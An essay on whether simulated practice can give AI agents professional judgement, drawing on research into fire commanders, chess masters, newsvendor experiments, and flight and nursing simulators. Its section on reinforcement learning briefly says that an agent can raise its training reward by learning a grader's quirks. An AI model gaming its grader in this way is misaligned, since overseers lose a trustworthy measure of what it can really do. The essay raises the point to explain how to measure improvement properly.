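# Can simulated experience give AI agents the judgement of seasoned professionals?

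## What professional judgement is and how people and AI agents acquire skill

Professional judgement is the ability to decide well when no rule settles the matter and the information is incomplete. A café manager needs it to order bread for a holiday weekend, because ordering too much wastes bread, ordering too little leaves customers without sandwiches, and the manager must order before knowing how many people will come. People get better at such decisions over years of seeing how earlier ones turned out. AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps towards a goal, now make some of the same decisions, but they learn from text and from trial and error in software. Some developers train them in simulated workplaces, hoping that this can replace years on the job. Whether this works depends on what an experienced manager has that a newcomer lacks.

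Suppose a public holiday falls on a Monday. A newcomer ordering for a bakery repeats last Saturday's order, while a veteran expects people to stock up on the Saturday before the holiday. Huber (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods*, analysed daily sales from 141 bakery shops in Germany and described several patterns of this kind. Sales on a public holiday resemble Sunday sales, whatever the weekday. Sales are also unusual on a working day between a holiday and the weekend, because many people take it off. The same holiday can raise or reduce sales depending on the shop's location. Demand returns to normal a week later, so anyone who copies the previous week's figures gets the order wrong for both the holiday and the week after.

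This is hard to learn because each holiday comes only once a year, some holidays move between weekdays, and Christmas is unlike any other day. Experts look for a comparable day in earlier years and check how far its sales differed from normal at the time. Huber built this method into a forecasting model. In one example, sales on a special day were 30% above normal one year and 20% above normal the next. Giving the more recent year twice the weight produces an expected increase of about 23%.

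A forecast still leaves the order to decide. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and in its simplest form it has an exact answer. The best order is the quantity Q for which

P(demand ≤ Q) = cost of a missing loaf / (cost of a missing loaf + cost of a leftover loaf).

If the café loses €3 of profit for each loaf it is short and €1 for each loaf left over, the ratio is 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, and the manager should order enough to cover demand on three out of four such Saturdays. That is usually well above average Saturday demand.

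The veteran's advantage starts with situation recognition, which means quickly seeing what kind of case one faces, and so what to expect and what to do. Recognition depends on valid cues, which are observable signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, such as the Monday holiday on the calendar. People learn these cues from feedback on the results of their decisions, and they learn best when it is prompt and unambiguous. Bread left on the shelf at closing time is better feedback than an empty shelf at noon, because when the bread runs out the manager never learns how many more loaves would have sold. Judgement involves more than recognition. A manager who sees at once that this is a stocking-up Saturday must still weigh waste against disappointed regulars, and must decide what to do if snow is forecast and no earlier year is similar.

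### When experience produces skill

Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust this sort of expertise. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they reported that after several years of trying to locate their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted the economist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation brings to mind stored information, which supplies the answer.

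If intuition is recognition, it is reliable only under two conditions. The setting must be regular enough to contain valid cues, whether or not the expert can name them. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Where either condition fails, a person may still have strong intuitions, and they will feel no different from reliable ones. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the setting and the person's history in it, and giving little weight to the person's confidence.

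Feedback that is quick and clear can still be wrong, which complicates their account. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to check his hunches. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such settings "wicked". Another complication is that expertise varies by task within a single profession. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and it is difficult for anyone, including the auditors, to see the limits of their skill.

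A high-validity setting can still involve uncertainty. No poker player knows the next card, yet Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity setting because the odds are stable and better play reliably improves the chances of winning. Uncertainty does increase the amount of practice required. A player who makes only even-money bets with a 60% chance of success will fail to come out ahead about 37% of the time after ten bets, and about 3% of the time after a hundred. After only ten rounds of feedback, a good player can easily change a sound strategy, or a bad player keep a poor one, because of misleading results.

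Bread ordering has the same structure, and experiments on the newsvendor problem show how much the quantity of feedback matters. People tend to order too close to average demand, even when the costs of surplus and shortage are very unequal. *Managers and Students as Newsvendors* (Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann, 2012) found broadly the same bias in experienced procurement managers as in students, and the managers made no better use of information or training. But *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (Brokesova, Deck and Peliova, 2025) sped the task up so that participants saw a result every few seconds, and the bias largely disappeared. According to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, an account of the study from the Culverhouse College of Business at Deck's university, participants saw hundreds of outcomes, compared with a few dozen in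 earlier experiments, where one lucky result could entrench a bad strategy. The experiments suggest that seeing the same order quantity play out many times helped more than being free to try many different quantities.

*Expertise*, a set of course notes by Collins, describes a less encouraging result from a bidding game. Ball and colleagues gave 72 MBA students 20 attempts at buying a company. In the standard version of the game, only the owner knows the company's true value, and the company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid above the true value. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a bid of 60 wins companies worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the right bid is zero. Only five students worked this out. Collins takes this as a case where the conditions for expertise held but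 no expertise developed. The conditions seem weaker than that, because a third of completed purchases turn a profit by luck whatever the bid, and 20 noisy rounds are hardly prolonged practice.

### Where business decisions fall

Most business decisions fall between poker and picking stocks, which Kahneman and Klein regard as close to pure chance. Klein told the consulting firm McKinsey that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are far above the worst cases, so an executive's intuition is worth considering as one piece of evidence. Kahneman was warier and would trust experts mainly on problems they had met many times.

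Pricing is among the more favourable cases. When Washington State privatised liquor sales in 2012, shops had to price a category that many of them had never sold. Huang, Ellickson and Lovett (2022), in *Learning to Set Prices*, followed the market from the start and found that prices converged on the levels that maximise profit. Retailers learned faster on products with more precise sales information. Their worst early mistakes were on products for which local demand differed most from demand in states that had privatised earlier. However, in work reported by ESMT Berlin (2026), a business school, researchers argue that firms can draw the wrong lessons from their own sales data if they adjust prices, advertising and stock without coordinating the changes.

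Hiring offers useful cues but poor feedback. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw whether an applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom group and could overrule the test. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, the top group stayed 12 days longer on average than the middle group, which stayed 17 days longer than the bottom group. These are large differences for jobs with a median tenure of 99 days. Testing lengthened tenure by about 15%, and where managers made more exceptions, their hires left sooner. The test was therefore a valid cue, and managers' own impressions on average made the result worse. One likely reason is that recruiters seldom learn how their choices turn out, and almost never how a rejected applicant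 would have done. Tenure is only one measure of a good hire, however, and these managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, so some of the exceptions may reflect haste more than misplaced confidence.

Acquisitions meet both conditions poorly. A manager makes few of them, each differs from the last, and even years later people can disagree about whether a deal worked. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (Zollo, 2009) examined mergers between US banks and found that when managers thought more highly of their past deals, their next one tended to perform worse. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, could produce this pattern, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effect grew stronger as managers accumulated deals. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005), an earlier version of the work, calls this a "confidence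 trap", in which managers facing hard-to-read outcomes treat the amount of their experience as a measure of their competence and become more confident than their skill warrants. The effect was weaker where banks had more varied experience and had written down what they learned.

### How an agent acquires its competence

An AI agent usually acquires its competence in several ways, each building on the last, and what serves as experience differs in each.

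The process begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: about 0.7 if the model gave it 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The model's experience is text that other people wrote, and its feedback is the next token. This feedback is excellent by Kahneman and Klein's standard because it is immediate and unambiguous, and the model receives it trillions of times. But it measures only how well the model predicts text. A model may learn from a thousand accounts of holiday trading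 without ever having placed an order that went wrong. The training text also lacks what experts know but nobody has written down. For example, researchers interviewed nurses who could spot infections in newborns before blood tests did, and some of the cues they uncovered had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature.

Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. An example may be a question with a good answer, or the full record of someone completing a task with the tools that the agent will use. The arithmetic is much the same as before. The experience comes from the demonstrator, and the feedback is the difference between what the demonstrator did next and what the model would have done. This works well for teaching procedure and house style, but the model learns from someone else's decisions without being shown the results of its own. For example,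 an agent trained only on competent managers' records may have had few examples of what to do after ordering four times as much bread as needed.

Reinforcement learning supplies those consequences. It trains a model to repeat actions that scored well. The training takes place in an environment, the software in which the agent acts and which responds to its actions. An environment for café managers might contain an inbox, a supplier's order form, a calendar, a till and a program that generates customers. After the agent runs the café for a simulated month, a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, assigns the reward, the score that training tries to raise. In one common scheme, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training program adjusts the model according to how far each attempt's reward is from the group's average. If three attempts out of eight succeed,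 with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375. The difference is +0.625 for each success, which makes its actions more likely, and −0.375 for each failure, which makes its actions less likely.

In simulated practice, a person or an agent learns by attempting a task repeatedly in an artificial setting and getting feedback. An agent learns here from its own experience, with the reward as feedback. This is attractive for developing judgement because the agent can get far more experience than a person. A manager sees perhaps forty Easters in a career, while an agent can go through thousands in a training run. But simulated practice has hazards much like those of human learning. If the agent gets only one score after a hundred actions, it cannot tell from it which ones mattered. Useless steps in a successful attempt are reinforced as much as the decisive one, and it takes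 many repetitions to separate them. A faulty grader also makes the environment wicked. If it counts every order as delivered once the agent presses "send", the agent has no reason to learn to check. Finally, the environment contains only the cues that its designers included or that came in with real data. If the simulated customers do not stock up before a Monday holiday, the agent will firmly learn not to expect it.

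A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so an agent that runs a shop for three months is still the same model at the end. Anything it carries over from one week to the next must reach it as text in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Developers therefore often let agents keep written notes. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs put a model in charge of a small office shop and gave it a notes tool and web search. With notes, the agent's experience is its record of its own work, and its feedback is whatever results it or a person has written there. A note to double the bread order before Whit Monday works as well as a memory if the agent opens the file and realises it is time, whereas the date itself would remind a human veteran. Zollo's study of bankers suggests that written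 notes also have value of their own, because organisations that wrote down their lessons were less prone to superstition about their own success.

### Three questions for the cases

An AI agent may make the same mistakes as a newcomer for different reasons. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) describes a Stockholm café where the agent orders far too much bread on some days and misses the bakery's deadline on others. Andon Labs, which set up the café, blames a limited context window, which makes the agent forget what it has already ordered. If so, the agent may know perfectly well how a holiday weekend affects demand. The remedy depends on whether agents fail to recognise situations or lack something else, such as memory, follow-through or the habit of checking, because practice at reading situations will do little for an agent that has lost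 track of its own orders.

How much simulated practice improves an agent's decisions is also unsettled. A rising reward during training is weak evidence of improvement, because an agent can raise its score by learning the grader's quirks. Better evidence comes from testing the same model before and after practice on new cases, with a measure of success that the training did not use.

Transfer means improvement on tasks or in settings other than those practised. An agent trained in simulation would need its gains to carry over to real and unfamiliar situations. Fidelity, or how closely a simulation matches the real setting, may not be decisive. The sped-up ordering task that Brokesova and her co-authors used looks nothing like a shop, yet what people learned in it carried over to slower and more conventional versions of the problem. Those versions were also laboratory tasks, with the same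 decision at their core. A real café will sooner or later have a weekend that no designer imagined. The useful skill then is noticing that the case does not fit any familiar pattern and slowing down, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of genuine expertise.

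## How fire commanders, chess masters and physicists learn to recognise situations

Gary Klein formed his view of intuition by listening to firefighters. In 1985 he and two colleagues set out to learn how fire commanders, who decide where to send crews and equipment, make decisions when they have only seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), they interviewed 26 officers who had at least 12 years of experience and averaged 23. Each officer told the story of a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it, built a timeline and asked about every point at which the officer could have acted differently. The 32 incidents contained 156 such points.

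In 127 of the 156 decisions (81%), the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for it. Officers compared options in only 18 decisions and devised a new course of action in the other 11. They made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and rarely thought of themselves as having decided anything. These results differed from standard decision theory, in which people list all their options and score each one, even more than the researchers had expected. They had guessed that officers would weigh two options at a time, and had thought that guess radical.

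Interviews capture only what people remember, and the researchers did not formally check whether two of them would classify a decision the same way. But the result contradicted their own hypothesis, and they had probed first for signs of calculation and comparison. Other researchers had also come to see sizing up the situation as central. Lipshitz (1993), in *Decision Making in Realistic Settings*, reviewed nine models of how people decide outside the laboratory and found that all nine included sizing up the situation.

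How often people go straight from recognition to action is less certain. In a chapter of the same book, Klein reports a second study of fire officers, limited to the less routine command decisions. Experts relied on recognition in 58% of 48 decisions and novices in 46% of 33. With so few decisions, that gap could easily be due to chance. Experienced design engineers, who were under no time pressure, relied on recognition in 60% of difficult decisions, so time pressure is not the only reason people decide this way.

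### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein calls the process recognition-primed decision making. Recognising a situation brings a possible action to mind, but the decision maker can still change or reject it.

A commander answered a call about a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke at the front, went down to the basement and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He judged it to be a vertical fire that had only just started. Having matched the situation to a type, he had a realistic goal of putting the fire out before it spread, and he knew to check next how far up the chute it had climbed. He expected his crews to get above the fire in time, and he knew that the usual response was to send hoses to the floors above.

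Fire commanders usually recognise a situation as a familiar type and seldom match it to a particular past case. The interviewers looked hard for officers who were reminded of an earlier fire and found only three instances. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, hundreds of house fires had merged in the officers' memories into a general sense of how house fires behave.

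If there is time, the commander imagines how an action would play out before ordering it. At one rescue, a semi-conscious woman hung from the metal supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined the crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger everyone, while fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A different strap had the same drawbacks, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain. Then he thought of the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He decided in less than a minute, without comparing any two options. He took the first one that seemed good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing.

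But in his mental run-through he had overlooked that ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in heavy coats. The woman slipped out of hers, and luckily a ladder crew below caught her. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler, but he only thought of that afterwards.

People also use mental simulation to work out what is going on, and this can fail badly. Klein discusses an Israeli general who was tracking a Libyan airliner. The general could not imagine why an innocent pilot would behave as this one did, so he concluded that the flight was not innocent and ordered it forced down. The airliner had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died. Klein finds it hard to name a better way of deciding, even in hindsight. But failing to imagine an innocent explanation is weak evidence that none exists, and it deserves little weight when a mistake would kill so many people.

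### When an expectation fails

The most important step comes after the action has begun. Recognising a situation creates expectations, so a commander can discover a mistake when events contradict them. In the apartment building, the crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front, saw smoke under the eaves, and pictured how the fire must have reached the fourth floor and spread along the hall. He gave up trying to put it out, called for more crews and began a search and rescue. The front stairway, which he had ignored until then, became important because residents needed it to escape.

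Expectations are most useful when they are definite. At a plastics factory, another commander expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the heart of the fire. After about half a minute the smoke had not changed, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. A commander who only vaguely hoped the water would help might have kept spraying for much longer.

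An expectation can be useful even when the expert cannot say what has gone wrong. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, directly beneath them. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and his colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do. He did not realise that the fire was in the basement, but he recognised that it was not the fire he had taken it for, which was enough to save his crew.

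Only three of the 156 decisions began with a mismatch of this kind. It is also easy to skip reassessing a decision, because by then the person has committed to a plan. Lipshitz names earlier commitments and unrecognised assumptions as the main obstacles, and recommends remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate.

Commanders can recognise that a case is new without knowing how to handle it. Three of the 32 incidents were stages of a single enormous fire at an oil pumping station, where a tank had ruptured in midwinter. The local commanders had never seen anything like it. Officers matched 87% of their decisions in the other incidents to something familiar, but only 10 of 22 in this fire. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third planning. One said, "our heads were like stone." Klein and colleagues say the fire reduced these veterans to the level of novices. They contained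 it after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what was needed.

### Rules and preparation

Commanders also need experience to judge when to apply a rule. At a chemical plant, one commander faced a fire near storage tanks that might explode. Foam is best for smothering a chemical fire, and water is best for cooling a tank. A novice might have started with foam, or used both at once and diluted the foam until it was useless. The commander cooled the tanks until he judged from the steam and heat waves coming off them that they were safe, then switched to foam.

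Klein and his colleagues looked for rules that a complete novice could follow safely and found none. The rule "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" helps only someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. Experienced firefighters feel a weakened roof go spongy underfoot, but to a beginner every roof can feel spongy. This fits Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account of learning. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) summarises that account: novices apply explicit rules to features they can identify without experience, and only later learn to see which features matter in a situation.

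Expectations also help people prepare. A commander who expects a fire to spread can call for more crews before it does, and a few minutes' delay can be decisive. Even veterans sometimes forget to prepare. One went down to inspect a fire in the lower basement of a restaurant without a hose crew, thinking he would be quicker without them. Once he had found the fire, he lost valuable time climbing back up to fetch the crew and guiding them down.

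### What chess masters see

Klein had to rely on officers' accounts of their own thinking, but chess allows a more direct test of what experts see. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players placed fewer pieces correctly than the beginner had on real positions.

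The master's memory was therefore not unusually good in general. Chase and Simon argue that strong players see familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, where beginners see separate pieces. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. In a follow-up test, the master recognised four of the nine positions from games he knew, but he rebuilt those only slightly better than the rest (83% of pieces correct, against 79%). Like the fire commanders, he seems to have relied more on types of situation than on particular cases.

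Three players is a very small sample, but the results agree with earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. *Chunks in Expert Chess Memory* describes how later researchers repeated the tasks with different equipment and got closely matching results, although their masters used larger chunks. One finding has needed correction, because experts do have a small advantage on random boards, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*. This is compatible with chunking, since a random arrangement will sometimes contain a familiar group of pieces by chance.

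Remembering a chess position is different from playing it well. De Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones, while weaker players spend much of their time analysing bad moves. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, therefore treat masters' memory for positions as a by-product of understanding how games develop. A master recognises a position as one moment in a struggle between two plans, much as a commander recognises a stage in the course of a fire.

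### How physicists sort problems

People can also recognise the wrong thing. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics.

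The two groups made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for the experts and 8.6 for the novices, but sorted the problems differently. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Experts grouped problems that looked different but called for the same principle, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Of the 20 kinds of pile participants described, only five appeared in both groups. The experts were also slower, taking 45 seconds per problem on the first sort against 30 for the novices, apparently because recognising the principle behind an unfamiliar problem took more work than noticing the objects in it.

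The researchers then wrote 20 new problems for which sorting by appearance would give different groups from sorting by principle. One pair had identical descriptions but different questions, so each problem required a different principle. A novice sorted the new set entirely by appearance. He put two problems under conservation of energy because their wording was about energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the 20 by the intended principle.

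When the researchers asked eight novices and eight experts to mark the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was, the two groups chose much the same ones. The experts marked fewer, and the novices had marked nearly all of these too, which suggests that the novices had not overlooked important words. But the experts also spoke of features that the text did not state, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of outside forces, and these led them to a principle. Novices almost never mentioned such features. One novice could say a good deal about inclined planes, including the angle, the mass of the block and the friction, but did not connect any of it to a way to solve a problem.

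The contrast between experts and novices may be less sharp than the original results from eight undergraduates suggested. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave similar tasks to three introductory classes and got different results.

### Five novice errors

Taken together, these studies suggest five errors to look for when a newcomer, whether a person or an AI agent, handles a case badly.

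1. Surface matching: treating a case like an earlier one because the two look alike, although they work differently. It shows up when changing the details of a case, but not its underlying problem, changes the response.
2. Missed cues: overlooking a sign that an expert would act on, or seeing it without drawing the conclusion. The record should show that the sign was available at the time.
3. No expectations: acting without any idea of what should happen next, and so carrying on when it does not happen.
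4. No early preparation: waiting until a need is obvious before arranging the people, supplies or time to meet it.
5. Rules applied without regard to context: following a sound rule where it does not fit, or following two sound rules in the wrong order.

The evidence is strongest for the first two errors, because researchers watched novices make them in experiments. Evidence for the other three comes mostly from interviews with experts, who sometimes described what they thought a novice would do. The same mistake can also have different causes. A café manager who runs out of bread before a holiday may have missed the date, or seen it and failed to order in time.

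A checklist can make up for missed cues, but it can hinder someone who already knows where to look. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Trainees were more accurate if they first read a list of the features visible in the picture, presumably because it pointed out things they would have overlooked. Experienced doctors were less accurate with the list, perhaps because it disrupted their own way of looking.

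### Where experience misleads

Years of practice do not always correct these errors, and can make them worse in what Robin Hogarth called wicked settings. Hogarth's physician, who spread typhoid while diagnosing it, was learning from results he had caused. Suppose that 5 in every 100 patients would have developed typhoid anyway, and that an examination with unwashed hands infects half of the others. Even if the physician picks patients at random, about 52% of those he examines will fall ill, against 5% of those he passes over. His record will look impressive, and each new case will add to his confidence. He could discover his mistake only by washing his hands or leaving some of the patients he suspects unexamined. Similarly, a shopkeeper who doubts that a product will sell may put it on the bottom shelf and so cause it to fail.

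In other fields the feedback is accurate, but the cues are too weak for people to use well. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with formulas or other mechanical methods. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In one study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out how each of 29 clinicians weighed the results of a personality test, and turned those weights into a formula. The formula almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the same weights without the clinician's day-to-day variation.

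A veteran who loses to a formula may still have learned from experience, since a beginner might do worse. Comparing veterans with beginners tests this directly, and some of the results are also discouraging. Larrick and Feiler report early studies in which practising clinical psychologists made no better diagnoses than psychology students. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting. Some professions do learn from experience, but prestige is evidently a poor guide to which ones. In a review, the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff.

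### Practice and adaptability

Even where cues are reliable and feedback is good, people can stop improving. A tennis player who faces only beginners for 10,000 hours will not become a champion. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that the highest levels of skill require deliberate practice, which means conscious work on a specific task that the learner cannot yet do comfortably. He estimated that reaching those levels typically takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours.

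Researchers disagree about how much of expertise deliberate practice explains. The 10,000-hour figure came from finding experts and adding up their hours of practice. Larrick and Feiler point out that people who show early talent are more likely to keep practising. So the figure may describe how long a gifted person needs. It also leaves out people who practised as long without becoming experts, so it cannot show how much of the difference between people is due to practice. Some chess players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. Kahneman and Klein also give talent a role, noting that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could follow when shown but could not find themselves.

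Psychologists also disagree about how much experts deliberate after long practice. In the Dreyfus account, which Rousse and Scapini defend, experts in familiar situations act without deliberating at all. The chess researcher Fernand Gobet objects that this leaves out too much of the analysis experts do. The fire commanders' behaviour partly supports both sides, because they seldom compared options but often took a few seconds to imagine how an action would turn out.

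The developmental psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two results of long practice. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar tasks but struggle when conditions change. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can alter them or invent new ones. Routine expertise is enough for most working days, so the difference may go unnoticed until something unusual happens.

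One rescue that Klein studied shows adaptive expertise. A driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors would not open, and firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. The commander noticed that the crash had severed the roof supports. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, went over the plan at least twice, and then did it. In medicine, Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which kidney specialists drew on basic science more than students did when the symptoms were complex. Understanding causes seems to help most when no familiar pattern fits.

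Experience has limits, though. The commanders at the pumping station understood fire very well but did not know how to fight one on that scale. Larrick and Feiler conclude that repeating the same kind of case brings diminishing returns, and that learners eventually need more varied and difficult cases. Such cases come up slowly in ordinary work and in no useful order, and a fire officer can serve for decades without meeting the most important one.

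## What simulators have taught pilots, clinicians and managers

Simulators can give trainees practice with cases that come up too rarely in ordinary work. An instructor can simulate an engine failure in a student's third flying lesson, or a cardiac arrest on a mannequin every afternoon for a week. This practice is useful only if it transfers to real aircraft and patients. Aviation researchers have studied that question since the 1940s, helped by flying hours being expensive and easy to count.

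### Flying hours saved

Their usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the number of real training hours saved divided by the number of simulator hours spent:

ratio = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed with it) / simulator hours.

Suppose students need 10 flight hours to learn a set of manoeuvres, but only 7 after 5 hours in a simulator. The ratio is (10 − 7)/5, or 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. A ratio below 1 can still save money if the simulator is much cheaper to run than the aircraft. The ratio also leaves out safety, which is the main reason for practising some emergencies on the ground.

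The ratio falls as simulator hours grow. *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer* (Povenmire and Roscoe, 1972) measured how fast it falls. The researchers randomly divided beginners on a private pilot course at the University of Illinois into four groups. Each group spent a different number of hours in a Link trainer, a mock cockpit on the ground, alongside lessons in a small aircraft.

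| Hours in the trainer | Average flight hours to pass | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Flight hours saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The 11-hour group saved an average of 0.68 flight hours per trainer hour, but the last four trainer hours together saved only about 40 minutes of flying. With an instructor, an hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, so another trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 16/22, or 0.73, of a flight hour. The break-even point came between the fourth and fifth trainer hours.

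The decline probably occurs because the first hours in a ground trainer teach what it reproduces well, such as reading the instruments and doing things in the right order. Further hours mostly repeat those lessons, and what the student still lacks can only be learned in the air. Ground training also couldn't reduce flight time below about 25 hours, because instructors needed that long just to introduce everything on the final test, however quickly the student learned.

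The exact ratios are less trustworthy than the shape of the curve. They come only from the 46 of 65 students who passed. A second measure, based on each student's learning curve, gave almost the same savings, but students varied so much that chance could explain them. An earlier group with 11 hours in the same model of trainer had saved 11 flight hours instead of about 7. Chance could also explain that difference, though Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had lost enthusiasm for a trainer that kept breaking down. If so, the ratio depends on the teaching as well as the trainer.

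Later evidence supports this. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Rantanen and Talleur found that simulators without a visual display became less cost-effective after about ten hours. They also found that simulators helped about as much with flying by sight as with flying by instruments, which suggests that much of visual flying consists of procedures students can learn on the ground.

### From the mannequin to the patient

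Medical researchers have run far more studies and, unlike the flight researchers, have measured what happens to the people in the professional's care. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies of 35,226 trainees. The studies compared people who had trained on simulators with people who had not, or with the same people before the training. The simulators ranged from plastic models to virtual reality.

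The review gives each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores usually spread. Simulation raised scores on knowledge tests by 1.20 standard deviations and ratings of how well trainees carried out a task by 1.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.09 puts the average trained person ahead of about 86% of untrained people. When researchers watched trainees with real patients, the trainees' work improved by 0.81. Results for the patients, including discomfort, complications and survival, improved by 0.50, which would mean that the average patient of a trained person did better than about 69% of the patients of untrained people. In the 14 randomised trials that measured effects on patients, the improvement was 0.37.

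Part of this decline probably reflects how researchers measured skill. They usually tested trainees on the simulator they had practised on, and only about one measure in six used a different one. Such scores show that people improve at what they practise, which is weaker evidence than showing that the skill transfers. In two studies, researchers trained people in one procedure and tested them on another, such as removing a gallbladder and then an appendix, and the trained group did slightly worse. But a smaller effect on patients does not prove that trainees lost their skill when they moved to the ward, because a patient's recovery also depends on the illness and the rest of the staff.

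Comparing simulation with no training is also a weak test. Only 4% of the outcomes failed to show a benefit, and Cook and colleagues questioned whether more such comparisons were needed. Nursing schools faced a harder choice because they wanted to use simulation in place of time with patients.

*The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned new students at ten US nursing schools to spend 25%, 50% or no more than 10% of their clinical hours in simulation over two years. Among the 666 students who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in nursing knowledge, instructors' ratings of clinical competence or pass rates on the national licensing exam. Nor did they differ significantly in their managers' ratings after six weeks, three months and six months at work.

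This is strong evidence, although the raters knew which group each nurse had been in. Graduates also had to pass the survey to their own managers, and weaker ones may not have done so. More students dropped out of the 50% group. One result favoured traditional training. Within six months, about 21% of traditionally trained nurses had taken charge of a shift, compared with 5% of those who had spent half their clinical hours in simulation. The groups may have worked in different kinds of hospital, but taking charge of a shift calls for judgement. Students in the 50% group also rated their own competence higher than the other students rated theirs, but managers saw no difference between the groups.

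The result also reflects the ward time that simulation replaced. Hospitals had been limiting what students could do, sometimes to watching, and instructors had too little time for each of them, so a student might learn very little in an hour on a ward. Simulation days also involved a lot of watching, since a student often played the nurse only once a day, for 15 to 30 minutes.

### Why more realism often adds little

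Geoffrey Norman and two colleagues reviewed studies that compared elaborate medical simulators with simple ones for tasks such as listening to hearts, surgical technique and managing a cardiac arrest. Trainees learned well with both kinds, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the elaborate ones. Aviation trainers had long assumed that the most realistic simulator would teach best.

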